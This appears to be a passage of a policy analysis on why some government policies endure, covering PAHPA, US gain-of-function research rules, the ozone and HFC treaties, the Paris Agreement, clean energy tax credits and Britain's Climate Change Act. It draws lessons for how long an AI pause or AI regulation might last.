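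Negotiators put a renewal of PAHPA into a large spending deal in December 2024. Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk attacked the whole package, and the shorter bill that replaced it left the renewal out. On November 24, 2026, Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the House draft on preempting state AI laws, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced another renewal. According to Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), the lapse has caused uncertainty among health agencies and suppliers. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the next one.

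The lapse has done less damage than it might seem, because most of the PAHPA provisions that expired in 2023 only authorized spending. Congress provides the money through separate, usually annual, laws, and it can do so even after an authorization expires. It did this in 2024 for the main grants to state health departments and hospitals, according to the Congressional Research Service. The lapse threatened only a few powers, such as temporarily reassigning state health workers in an emergency, and Congress extended seven of these provisions until the end of 2024.

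A place in the yearly budget may matter more to an AI safety programme than an up-to-date founding law. The health grants kept their money after their law expired, while the White House office had no staff even though its law was still in force.

BARDA has a budget of about $1.8 billion for 2026. In July, federal health agencies estimated that it would need $13.7 billion in 2027 and $33.2 billion over three years, compared with $5.3 billion over three years if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The three-year estimate is about six times the flat-funding total, a large gap even allowing for agencies' tendency to estimate their needs generously.

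The government can also change what a budget buys without changing its size. In May 2025 the health department cancelled its support for a bird flu vaccine from Moderna, including about $590 million that Biden's administration had awarded in its last week. In August Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced that BARDA would wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, and manufacturers can adapt them quickly to a new virus. Neither cancellation needed a vote in Congress. Trump's first administration had spent billions of dollars on the same technology in 2020, so he was reversing his own policy as much as Biden's.

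### Five policies on risky virus research

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other agent in ways that can make it deadlier, easier to catch or able to infect new species. Scientists use it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams alarmed many scientists by making a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

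That October Obama's White House stopped new federal funding for some of this research. The government has replaced its policy four times since.

| Policy | What it covers | How a project can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, 2014 (Obama) | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible through the air in mammals | The funding agency finds it urgently necessary for public health or national security |
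| Review system, 2017 (Trump) | Work likely to create or use an enhanced virus or other agent that could cause a pandemic | A health department panel weighs the risks and benefits, then the funder decides |
| Revised review, 2024 (Biden) | More agents and toxins, and a wider range of experiments | The researcher's institution reviews it; the riskiest work also needs federal review |
| Pause, 2025 (Trump) | "Dangerous" gain-of-function work on any infectious agent or toxin | An agency makes an exception and reports it to the White House |
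| Ban, 2026 (Trump) | The same kind of work on any biological agent | No federal money if the work meets the definition; a federal board reviews borderline projects |

Exceptions substantially narrowed the first pause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, stopped 21 projects in 2014 and later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

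The change of party in 2017 made surprisingly little difference. Obama's White House published criteria for a permanent review system in its last days, and Trump's administration adopted them before lifting the pause that December. The system had a weakness in that NIH staff decided which proposals to send to the review panel, and in its first few years they sent only about three.

Biden's successor was more hostile to his 2024 policy, which was due to apply from May 6, 2025. On May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. They took 441 days. A former official told NOTUS that the people who handled these issues in the White House kept leaving. The Trump administration had emptied the office that helped Biden's staff finish such policies, which delayed its own policy.

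The order kept the suspension in place until a replacement was ready, so delay made the pause longer, whereas official neglect normally weakens a pause. An AI pause could work the same way if the restriction lasted until the government approved a specific set of safety rules, though a new president could still cancel the whole order.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared on July 20. It lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The federal government will not fund work that seeks or is likely to achieve any of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of life's normal molecules and which existing immune systems might not recognise. If it is unclear whether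 a project meets the definition, a new board reviews it, normally within 90 days. An agency can ask for a 30-day review in a declared emergency or when the work is critical to national security. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal life science funding for up to five years.

The ban applies only to research that the government funds. Stopping privately funded work would require a new law, according to the policy. The ban also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern, so a scientist may use software to design a dangerous virus but may not use federal money to build one. The government can pause much of American virus research by withholding grants, but frontier AI companies fund their own work.

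The NIH's director called the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Even scientists who support tighter rules worry about its wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks it could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects the NIH suspended in 2025 were about tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

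Those projects stay suspended until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review system is running. The policy's deadlines for these steps fall between October 2026 and January 2027. The policy also requires the White House to review the rules at least every four years, so the next president will have an occasion to rewrite them even if he or she doesn't want to repeal them.

Neither party has been consistently more cautious. Obama began the first pause, and Trump ended it in his first term. Since the pandemic, Biden has tightened the rules and Trump has begun a stricter pause. Because all five policies came from the executive branch, laboratories have had to prepare for the rules to change whenever a president wanted.

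### Why Covid did not unite the parties

The number of deaths a disaster causes evidently does not decide how much political agreement it produces. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, yet the laws that followed the letters in 2002, 2004 and 2006 had broad support from both parties. Congress renewed the 2006 law twice, almost without opposition.

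In response to Covid, senators from both parties sponsored the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which passed less than three years after the first American deaths. But the pandemic did not produce a shared view of what had gone wrong. The anthrax attacks required little of most people, whereas the response to Covid closed schools and led to vaccine mandates, and many Americans came to see that response as part of the disaster. According to the Paragon Health Institute, some commentators wanted the next PAHPA renewal to restrain emergency powers and others wanted it to extend them. In 2026 a White House spokesperson was still blaming "the damaging Biden approach of prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates".

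People also disagree about where the virus came from. If it escaped from a laboratory, an obvious response is to stop dangerous experiments, but if it came from animals, scientists may need to study such viruses more closely. Each side therefore sees part of the other's remedy as dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology, for example, objects that the 2026 ban will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

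Even politicians who agree on a remedy have little to gain from paying for it in years without a crisis. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with federal disaster spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though they estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. BARDA's funding fits this pattern. Congress gave it tens of billions of dollars in emergency money during the pandemic and about $1.8 billion for 2026.

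These cases are few, and Covid may be an unusually bad one. It struck in an election year and continued under presidents of both parties, so each party had someone to blame. The attacks of 2001, by contrast, came at a time of rare national unity.

Covid is a reason to be less confident that a warning event would settle the politics of AI. An AI disaster might well lead to a law within a few years, but whether that law lasted would depend partly on whether people agreed about the cause, and partly on how the government responded. Records of what a model did could make the cause easier to establish than the origin of a virus, but the developer would hold most of them and might be facing lawsuits. If the government shut down AI services that people used every day, the shutdown could become the grievance, as school closures did during Covid.

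Trump's 2026 order on AI testing covered only hacking, the danger that Mythos had shown. Congress responded to past epidemics in a similarly narrow way. It added help for children to PAHPA after the 2009 influenza pandemic, which had hit them hard, and more provisions on infectious diseases after Ebola and Zika. Governments sometimes also act out of fear of something that has not yet happened. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work, partly because officials feared that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack.

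## Ozone protection and climate policy

In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. Two weeks later, scientists announced strong evidence that those chemicals had caused the hole over Antarctica. The United States has stayed in the protocol through six changes of party in the White House, but it has left the Paris climate agreement twice since 2020. Ozone depletion and climate change are similar in that both build up over decades, both come from gases that spread through the whole atmosphere, and a country that cuts its own emissions shares the benefit with everyone else.

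### How the Montreal Protocol works

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The 1987 Montreal Protocol froze CFC production at 1986 levels from 1989, then required cuts of 20 percent by 1993 and 50 percent by 1998. In 1990 members agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for rich countries to 1996.

They could move quickly because the treaty separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment speeds up the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers. Members try to agree unanimously, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most rich members and most poorer ones. The new schedule then binds every member about six months later, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

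An AI treaty with the same rule could lower its compute threshold as algorithms improve, without needing 67 votes in the Senate each time. Senators would probably find the rule harder to accept for AI than for CFCs, since they would be trusting future negotiators from the other political party with a much larger industry.

The treaty also used trade restrictions to penalize countries that stayed out. From 1990 members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Poorer countries had ten extra years to make the cuts, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay the added cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both objected to the original terms.

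### Why the chemical companies changed sides

American CFC producers fought ozone rules for most of a decade. In 1980 they and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose further restrictions, but in 1986 it endorsed international limits. The companies expected Congress or the courts to force new American rules anyway, and preferred a treaty that also bound their European and Japanese competitors. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements at higher prices. In March 1988 the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

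The treaty was also a very good bargain for the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates for the ozone treaty and for the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement. By these estimates, the ozone treaty would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Kyoto would cost them about $325 billion and bring benefits worth about $12 billion. The Kyoto benefits are low partly because that agreement bound only rich countries, and only for a few years, so the estimate is a poor guide to the value of a stronger climate treaty. It still helps explain why President George W. Bush could reject Kyoto in 2001 without losing much political support.

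A change of power tested the ozone policy in 1995, after Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. Representative Tom DeLay, one of the party's new leaders, introduced a bill to repeal the American phase-out of CFCs, and another Republican proposed delaying it. Neither bill passed. By then the deadline was months away and manufacturers had already built factories to make substitutes, so repeal would have hurt the companies that had obeyed the law.

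### The law on hydrofluorocarbons

The most common substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but warm the climate, in some cases thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs too. Their agreement, the Kigali Amendment, commits countries to cut HFCs by more than 80 percent over about three decades (Algya, 2022, *The Kigali Amendment*).

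In December 2020, before the Senate had voted on the amendment, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act as part of a large spending and Covid relief package. The act cuts the supply of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Donald Trump signed it less than eight weeks after taking the United States out of the Paris Agreement.

Some Republicans had asked Trump to send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). Joe Biden did, and the Senate approved it 69 to 27 on September 21, 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, had told senators it might count the vote in its annual ratings of them. Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment, Joining 137 Nations* also cites an industry forecast that the amendment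 would add 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027. Even so, more than half of Republican senators opposed moving to a vote, as Dillon (2022) reported in *Kigali climate treaty clears Senate hurdle*. Approval changed little inside the United States, because the AIM Act already required the cuts the amendment called for.

The second Trump administration has loosened rules made under the AIM Act but has not changed the act's main schedule. A 2023 rule limited how much the refrigerants in new equipment could warm the climate. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relaxed those limits for several industries in *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). The 2023 rule had restricted new supermarket systems to refrigerants with at most 150 or 300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, depending on the system. These systems may now use refrigerants with up to 1,400 times the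 effect until 2032. Cold storage warehouses have a temporary limit of 700 times, and some cooling equipment for chip factories has until 2030 to comply.

The EPA called the AIM Act "inherently inflationary" in the same document. But in a fact sheet, the EPA (2026) concedes that the act's obligations "must be met unless and until Congress amends federal law". The total supply of HFCs therefore still falls on schedule, while supermarkets may keep buying equipment that needs them.

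Much of the industry objected because of this mismatch. The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which once fought CFC rules under another name, joined equipment makers in criticising the delay. They said it undermined investments that manufacturers had already made, according to HPAC's *EPA Refrigerant Rule Puts U.S. Manufacturing Investment at Risk* (2026). In June, distributors and contractors challenged parts of the rule in court, arguing that it would raise demand for a product while the law was reducing its supply, according to PHCC (2026), one of the trade associations involved. HARDI, another of those associations, said the rule seemed to reflect the wishes of a narrow group of food retailers. In July, the environmental group NRDC (2026) filed its own challenge.

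Companies that have paid to comply with a policy can become its defenders, but here they did not get what they wanted. The limits that Congress left to the agency have not held, although the schedule that Congress wrote into law has held so far.

### Joining and leaving the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and reports on its progress. President Barack Obama joined without a Senate vote, on the grounds that the agreement put no binding new duties on the United States. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave. The agreement barred members from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the United States stayed in until November 4, 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again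 on February 19, 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The three-year bar had expired, so the second exit took only a year and became final on January 27, 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

The first waiting period lasted almost a full presidential term and left the final decision to the voters. With the four months' notice that Finke recommends for an AI agreement, Trump could have withdrawn the United States by October 2017. However, the delay preserved only formal membership. Trump's administration stopped pursuing the American target in 2017, and the agreement had no penalty for doing so. A long notice period in an AI agreement would achieve little if a government could turn inspectors away while it waited.

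In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies and treaties. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. It lists no ozone treaty, though it describes the review of other agreements as ongoing. Withdrawal from the climate convention takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026).

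The Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to 0, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate action*. That vote evidently did not prevent a president from moving to withdraw from the treaty 34 years later.

It is unclear how easily the next president could rejoin. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a president who wanted to return to the agreement would have to rejoin the convention first. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, which would let a president rejoin in about 90 days. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School told Carbon Brief that no court has tested this theory. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks that rejoining would require a new Senate vote and that there is therefore "no way back now". If she is right, a return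 would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which would make this exit much harder to reverse than Trump's first one.

Other countries have not followed the United States out, but a government that leaves can still obstruct those that remain. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that backed a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and the plan was put off.

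### The Inflation Reduction Act and its beneficiaries

Because a treaty gave so little protection, Democrats tried to make climate policy last by giving people a stake in it. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which passed without any Republican votes, created or enlarged 20 tax credits, including ones for wind farms, battery factories and electric cars. Its supporters hoped that voters and companies who gained from the credits would defend them against a later government.

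Most clean energy investment went to districts with Republican representatives. According to the Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q4 2024 Update*, companies put $289 billion into clean energy plants and factories between July 2022 and the end of 2024. Districts that Republicans held in 2025 received $223 billion of it, or 77 percent, and stood to receive the same share of another $524 billion in planned investment.

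In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders in a letter to keep some of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits. In *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (2025), Mihan and Fankhauser used the investment in Republicans' districts, their environmental records and how close their elections were to identify 32 who might vote against a full repeal. The Republican majority was three seats at most.

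In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that cancelled or phased out nearly all of the credits, so just one of those 32 members could have stopped it by switching sides. According to The Spokesman-Review, Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to gain most from the manufacturing credit, and all 17 voted for the bill. Only two House Republicans voted against the final version in July. One, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, was among the 32, but Mihan and Fankhauser had found no qualifying investment in his district, and he objected mainly to cuts in health care for the poor.

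The final law was milder than the House bill for some industries and harsher for others. Most of the details below come from the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and its second part.

| Credit for | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended in September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and energy efficiency | Ended in December 2025 |
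| New wind and solar plants | Only if construction began before July 5, 2026, or power flows before 2028 |
| Hydrogen | Construction must begin before 2028, five years earlier than before |
| Making clean energy parts | Kept, at about half the projected cost |
| New nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric plants, and storage | Kept in full for projects begun by the end of 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept |
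| Carbon capture | Kept, and about 40 percent larger for carbon that companies reuse |
| Biofuels and other clean fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029, but smaller for aviation fuel |

The need to pay for tax cuts explains part of this pattern. Ending the three vehicle credits alone saves about $190 billion through 2034. But repealing the credits for existing nuclear plants and carbon capture would also have saved more than $50 billion through 2033, by an earlier official estimate. Congress instead made the carbon capture credit more generous. Oil companies can use captured carbon to push more oil out of old wells, and farmers grow the crops for biofuels. Both groups already had close ties to the Republican Party. Wind, solar and electric cars had become symbols of the Democrats' climate policy, even in districts where factories made the parts.

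The law also mostly spared people who had already invested. Wind and solar plants begun before 2025 kept their older credits. Republican senators, some from states with a lot of wind power, won a longer deadline for new plants than the House had allowed. People who would have bought a car or built a factory later lost the most, and many of them did not yet know they would want the credit.

Voters had little reason to object, because few of them connected the new plants with the law. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 Americans in 2024 for *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* and measured how far each lived from a new project. The fifth who lived closest were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed one than the farthest fifth in the same state, but no more likely to think Biden's administration was responsible. Governors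 got the most credit, 8 points more than Biden. They also talked about the factories more often than the White House did, and no Republican governor credited Biden in the statements the researchers collected.

*Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared counties that received investment with similar ones that did not and found no consistent gain or loss for either party in the 2024 elections.

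Beneficiaries may still be able to protect a policy, despite these results. The surveys may have missed people who got jobs at the plants, and most of the planned money had not yet been spent when Congress voted. In another five years, more workers and towns might have depended on the credits. But a new policy usually faces its first hostile government within four or eight years, so benefits that take a decade to arrive come too late to protect it then. A party's existing allies seem to protect a policy much better than new beneficiaries in its districts do.

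### Britain's Climate Change Act

Climate policy lasted longer in Britain, where both main parties supported it at the start. Campaigners drafted a climate bill in 2005, and David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took it up in 2006 to improve his party's image. The Labour government had resisted the idea but did not want Labour to be the only major party against it. In October 2008 the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3, according to Power Magazine's *UK ministers OK legally binding targets in climate change bill*.

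Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) explains how the law works. The Act set a target for 2050, originally an 80 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels. To reach it, the government must set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, 12 years in advance, and publish a plan for meeting it. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the limits and reports on progress every year. Ministers must answer its reports but can reject its advice, so each government can choose its own methods without repealing the law.

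Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 survived the change from Labour to a Conservative-led coalition in 2010 and the change back to Labour in 2024. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the act's target to net zero, meaning that Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. The High Court also enforced the act against Conservative governments, ruling in July 2022 and again in May 2024 that their plans for meeting its emissions limits were unlawful.

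In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the act if her party won the next election. She had entered Parliament nine years after the 2008 vote. Reform UK, a right-wing party then leading in the polls, had already promised to drop the net zero target. In June 2026 the Commons approved the next limit by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The Conservatives and Reform opposed it, as Holder reported in *'A decisive moment'*.

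The act is still in force, but no government has yet wanted to repeal it, and one with a majority in the Commons could. Some results would remain after a repeal. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024, and building another would be expensive.

### Why the outcomes differed

High costs make a policy harder to keep, but in Britain the costs that people blamed on climate policy mattered more than the costs that experts expected. The Conservatives turned against the act in 2025, even though the Climate Change Committee's estimate of the cost of reaching net zero had fallen from between 1 and 2 percent of national income in 2019 to about 0.2 percent that year. Badenoch argued that the act had burdened the country with costs. Voters' energy bills had risen sharply in 2022, mainly because of gas prices.

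HFCs are a closer comparison because the same president signed a law against one group of greenhouse gases and withdrew from the main agreement on all the others. Most voters have never heard of HFCs, and no candidate has built a campaign around them. Carbon dioxide has divided American parties since at least the Kyoto debate. But John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, proposed a national cap on emissions, so the subject does not inevitably divide them. In both countries, a policy with supporters on the right lost many of them within two decades.

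HFCs and CFCs may have stayed out of that fight because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could also sell the replacements. By contrast, thousands of companies and many national governments produce fossil fuels, and a coal mine cannot switch to making solar panels. Cheap substitutes alone were not enough to prevent a fight over fossil fuels, since solar power was already among the cheapest sources of electricity when Congress cut its tax credit.

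Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, which makes a deal with the whole industry possible. But the CFCs that DuPont gave up earned about 2 percent of its revenue, whereas advanced models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Controls built into chips are closer to the ozone case, because Nvidia could sell chips with location checks to most of its current customers. If a law required these checks in every advanced chip, Nvidia would have little reason to campaign for repeal once it had paid for the redesign, and some reason to oppose a repeal that let competitors sell chips without them.

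## What the lasting policies had in common

The halt in nuclear testing and the ozone treaty have each lasted more than 30 years. Other policies that looked at least as secure on paper lasted only until a president disliked or ignored them. Political scientists have attributed these differences to the strength of the law, the breadth of the original majority, or the people who benefit once a policy is in force. Each explanation fits some cases but has clear exceptions.

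### Thirteen policies compared

The table lists the policies roughly in order of how well they held, from best to worst. "Both parties" means that many politicians on each side backed the policy at the start. "Substitute" means that people who had to give something up could get most of what they wanted in another way, and a dash means that nobody had to give anything up. The table leaves out the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union because they are too recent.

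| Policy | Legal form | Both parties | Organised beneficiaries | Substitute | Easy to check | Results outlast repeal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in nuclear testing | Custom, since 1998 | Partly | Weapons laboratories | Yes | Mostly | No | Held since 1992 |
| Ozone treaty and HFC law | Treaty, statute | Yes | Chemical companies | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Main schedules held |
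| British Climate Change Act | Statute | Yes | Some | Partly | Yes | Partly | In force; Conservatives promise repeal |
| Nunn–Lugar in Russia | Agreement, yearly funding | Yes | Contractors | Partly | Yes | Yes | Russia ended it after two decades |
| Chip export controls | Statute, agency rules | Yes | Few | Partly | No | No | In force; limits keep changing |
| American AI testing | Orders, voluntary agreements | Partly | Few | – | No | No | Testing continued; duty to report ended |
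| Limits on risky virus research | Executive policies | Partly | None | Partly | Partly | No | Replaced four times |
| White House pandemic office | Statute | Yes | None | – | Yes | No | Stood empty for about a year |
| Independence of the nuclear regulator | Statute | Yes | None | – | Yes | No | Lost in about a year |
| ABM Treaty | Ratified treaty | Yes | None | No | Mostly | No | United States left in 2002 |
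| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | No | Few | Partly | Yes | No | United States left in 2018 |
| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | No | Few | Partly | Partly | No | United States left in 2020 and 2026 |
| Clean energy tax credits | Statute | No | Many companies | – | Yes | Partly | Mostly ended or cut in 2025 |

Many of these entries are rough judgements, especially those marked "partly".

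### Strong laws, broad votes and inspections

A policy's legal form, by itself, says little about whether it will last. The pandemic office lost its staff despite having a statute, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty despite the Senate's almost unanimous approval, while the halt in nuclear testing has outlasted its legal basis. Statutes worked best where they set a duty that a court could enforce without judging policy, such as the yearly limit on HFCs. They did much less to keep an office staffed.

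Policies seem to need support from both parties to last, though that support doesn't guarantee they will. The Iran deal, the Paris Agreement and the clean energy credits all began with only one party behind them, and none survived intact under Donald Trump, the first Republican president to inherit them. Because all three cases involve the same president, they are weak evidence about Republicans in general. But a study of repealed laws by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead also supports the need for bipartisan backing. Eric Patashnik, a Brown University political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, described the study to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. He said a law that the whole majority party supported is more likely to be repealed than one that half of each party supported, even if the total vote was the same.

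Broad support can also vanish quickly. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drugs to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. The richest would have paid up to $800 extra, but opponents falsely claimed that everybody would. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later, according to Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. Laws can also last without support from both parties. President Barack Obama's health care law, the Affordable Care Act, passed in 2010 without a single Republican vote and is still in force.

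The halt in nuclear testing and the ozone rules lasted longest, and they are the only policies in the table that had a good substitute for what they restricted. Both also had powerful beneficiaries, so it is impossible to tell how much the substitute contributed. Ease of enforcement was a poorer guide to how long a policy lasted. The Iran deal failed even though it was easy to inspect, and the chip controls remain in place despite smuggling.

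Permanent results, such as the missiles destroyed under Nunn–Lugar, don't keep a policy alive, but they make its end less costly.

### Beneficiaries and opponents

The main theory of why policies create their own support comes from the political scientist Paul Pierson. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), he argued that policy feedback works both by giving people resources and incentives and by giving them information that shapes how they see the government and their own interests.

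The American pension system shows how much the first of these depends on timing. The original 1935 law taxed workers from 1937 but would not have paid pensions until 1942. Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous. It improved pensions again in 1950, after supporters began to worry about the programme's survival. Pensioners later became the most politically active age group in the country.

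The clean energy credits provided money but did little to inform voters, few of whom connected the new factories with the law. In February 2025 Emily Tucker of the consulting firm Capstone predicted in Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden’s climate strategy to the test* that most of the programmes would be safe because Republican districts benefited from them. Congress cut most of the credits that July. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* also blames local politics and the lack of organisation among workers.

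This failure is consistent with Pierson's theory, since he never claimed that money alone was enough. But it suggests that a law isn't safe just because its money reaches many districts. Spreading money widely can even weaken support. Patashnik and Zelizer give the example of Model Cities, a 1960s programme that was meant to concentrate aid on about a dozen struggling cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 districts eligible without adding money. Nobody gained enough to fight for the programme, and it disappeared a few years later.

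Patashnik emphasizes what happens to a reform's opponents more. His book *Reforms at Risk* argues, according to Brown University, that lasting reforms destroy the network of agencies and interests around a policy. When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it also arranged to close the agency that had protected airlines from competition, so airlines that wanted the old rules back would have no agency to ask. The tax reform of 1986, by contrast, removed many loopholes but left Congress's procedures for writing tax bills unchanged, and the loopholes returned after lobbyists resumed their work.

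The nuclear regulator fits this argument, because Congress left the promoters of nuclear power in other parts of government when it created the regulator. The halt in testing and the ozone treaty do not, because the weapons laboratories and DuPont remained powerful. Giving such opponents other work or other products to sell can evidently succeed as well as breaking them up.

That option matters for AI because a pause would provoke unusually capable opponents. Patashnik argues in a later book that a lasting backlash needs a motive, the means and an opportunity, according to SoRelle's review, *Countermobilization* (2025). Frontier AI companies would lose most of their business, they can afford to lobby, and they could appeal to Congress, the White House, the courts and the states. Everyone would share the benefits of a pause, but few people would feel them in daily life. Patashnik regards large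 losses for a few and scattered benefits for many as a warning sign of backlash.

### A carbon tax designed to last

Some policies are designed to be hard to reverse. In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) compared a government facing climate change to a smoker who pays somebody on Monday to hide the cigarettes on Thursday. They wanted climate policies that were hard to reverse from the start, won more support from the people they covered, and attracted people they did not yet cover. In their view, the initial difficulty of reversal only gives a policy time to win over both groups, which is essential.

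Levin and colleagues gave British Columbia's carbon tax as one example. The tax began in July 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars a tonne and was due to rise by 5 dollars a year. The province returned the money through cuts in other taxes and shared some with towns and school boards that had committed to becoming carbon neutral. Levin and colleagues expected this sharing to make the tax harder to remove, because towns and school boards would lose money.

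The tax survived the election of a party that had campaigned against it. The New Democrats took office in 2017 and raised it. But a New Democratic government ended the tax for consumers on April 1, 2025, as the federal government was removing its own consumer carbon tax (Government of B.C., 2025). The opposition leader complained that the government rushed the bill through in one day, and a Green legislator put the lost revenue at $3 billion (The Tyee, *BC Kills Toxic Consumer Carbon Tax*, 2025).

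British Columbia's tax spread, as its admirers had hoped, when Canada adopted a national carbon price. But the national tax became a main target for the federal Conservatives, and British Columbia abandoned its own when the national one ended. Expanding a policy can therefore create more opposition to it. Still, the consumer tax lasted almost 17 years, which would be more than enough for an AI policy needed only until 2036, though not for a restriction needed for as long as dangerous models were possible.

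### Repeal and weakening

Budget cuts, vacancies, waivers and lax enforcement can take away most of a policy's effect without any change to the law. The table includes four American policies whose statutes are still in force: the HFC phase-down, the chip controls, the pandemic office and the nuclear regulator. A study that counted only repeals would record all four as having survived, although the pandemic office lost its staff, the nuclear regulator lost its independence, and officials can now license chips that they once blocked under the same export law.

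Policies are also weakened much more often than they are repealed. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that in each of its first ten years, a federal programme has about a 1 percent chance of ending and a 4 or 5 percent chance of either ending or changing substantially. If those risks stayed constant, just under 10 percent of programmes would end within a decade, but between 34 and 40 percent would end or change substantially. Some of those changes would be improvements rather than weakening.

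The Affordable Care Act suggests that a law's burdens tend to go before its benefits. In the Watson Institute's *Healthy change* (2016), Patashnik predicted that Congress would not repeal the act but that it might erode. Republicans tried and failed to repeal it in 2017, but the act did lose its penalty for going without insurance, its tax on the most expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs. It kept the popular rule that insurers can't charge sick people more. An AI law that combined duties for companies with benefits such as research grants could likewise lose the duties and keep the grants.

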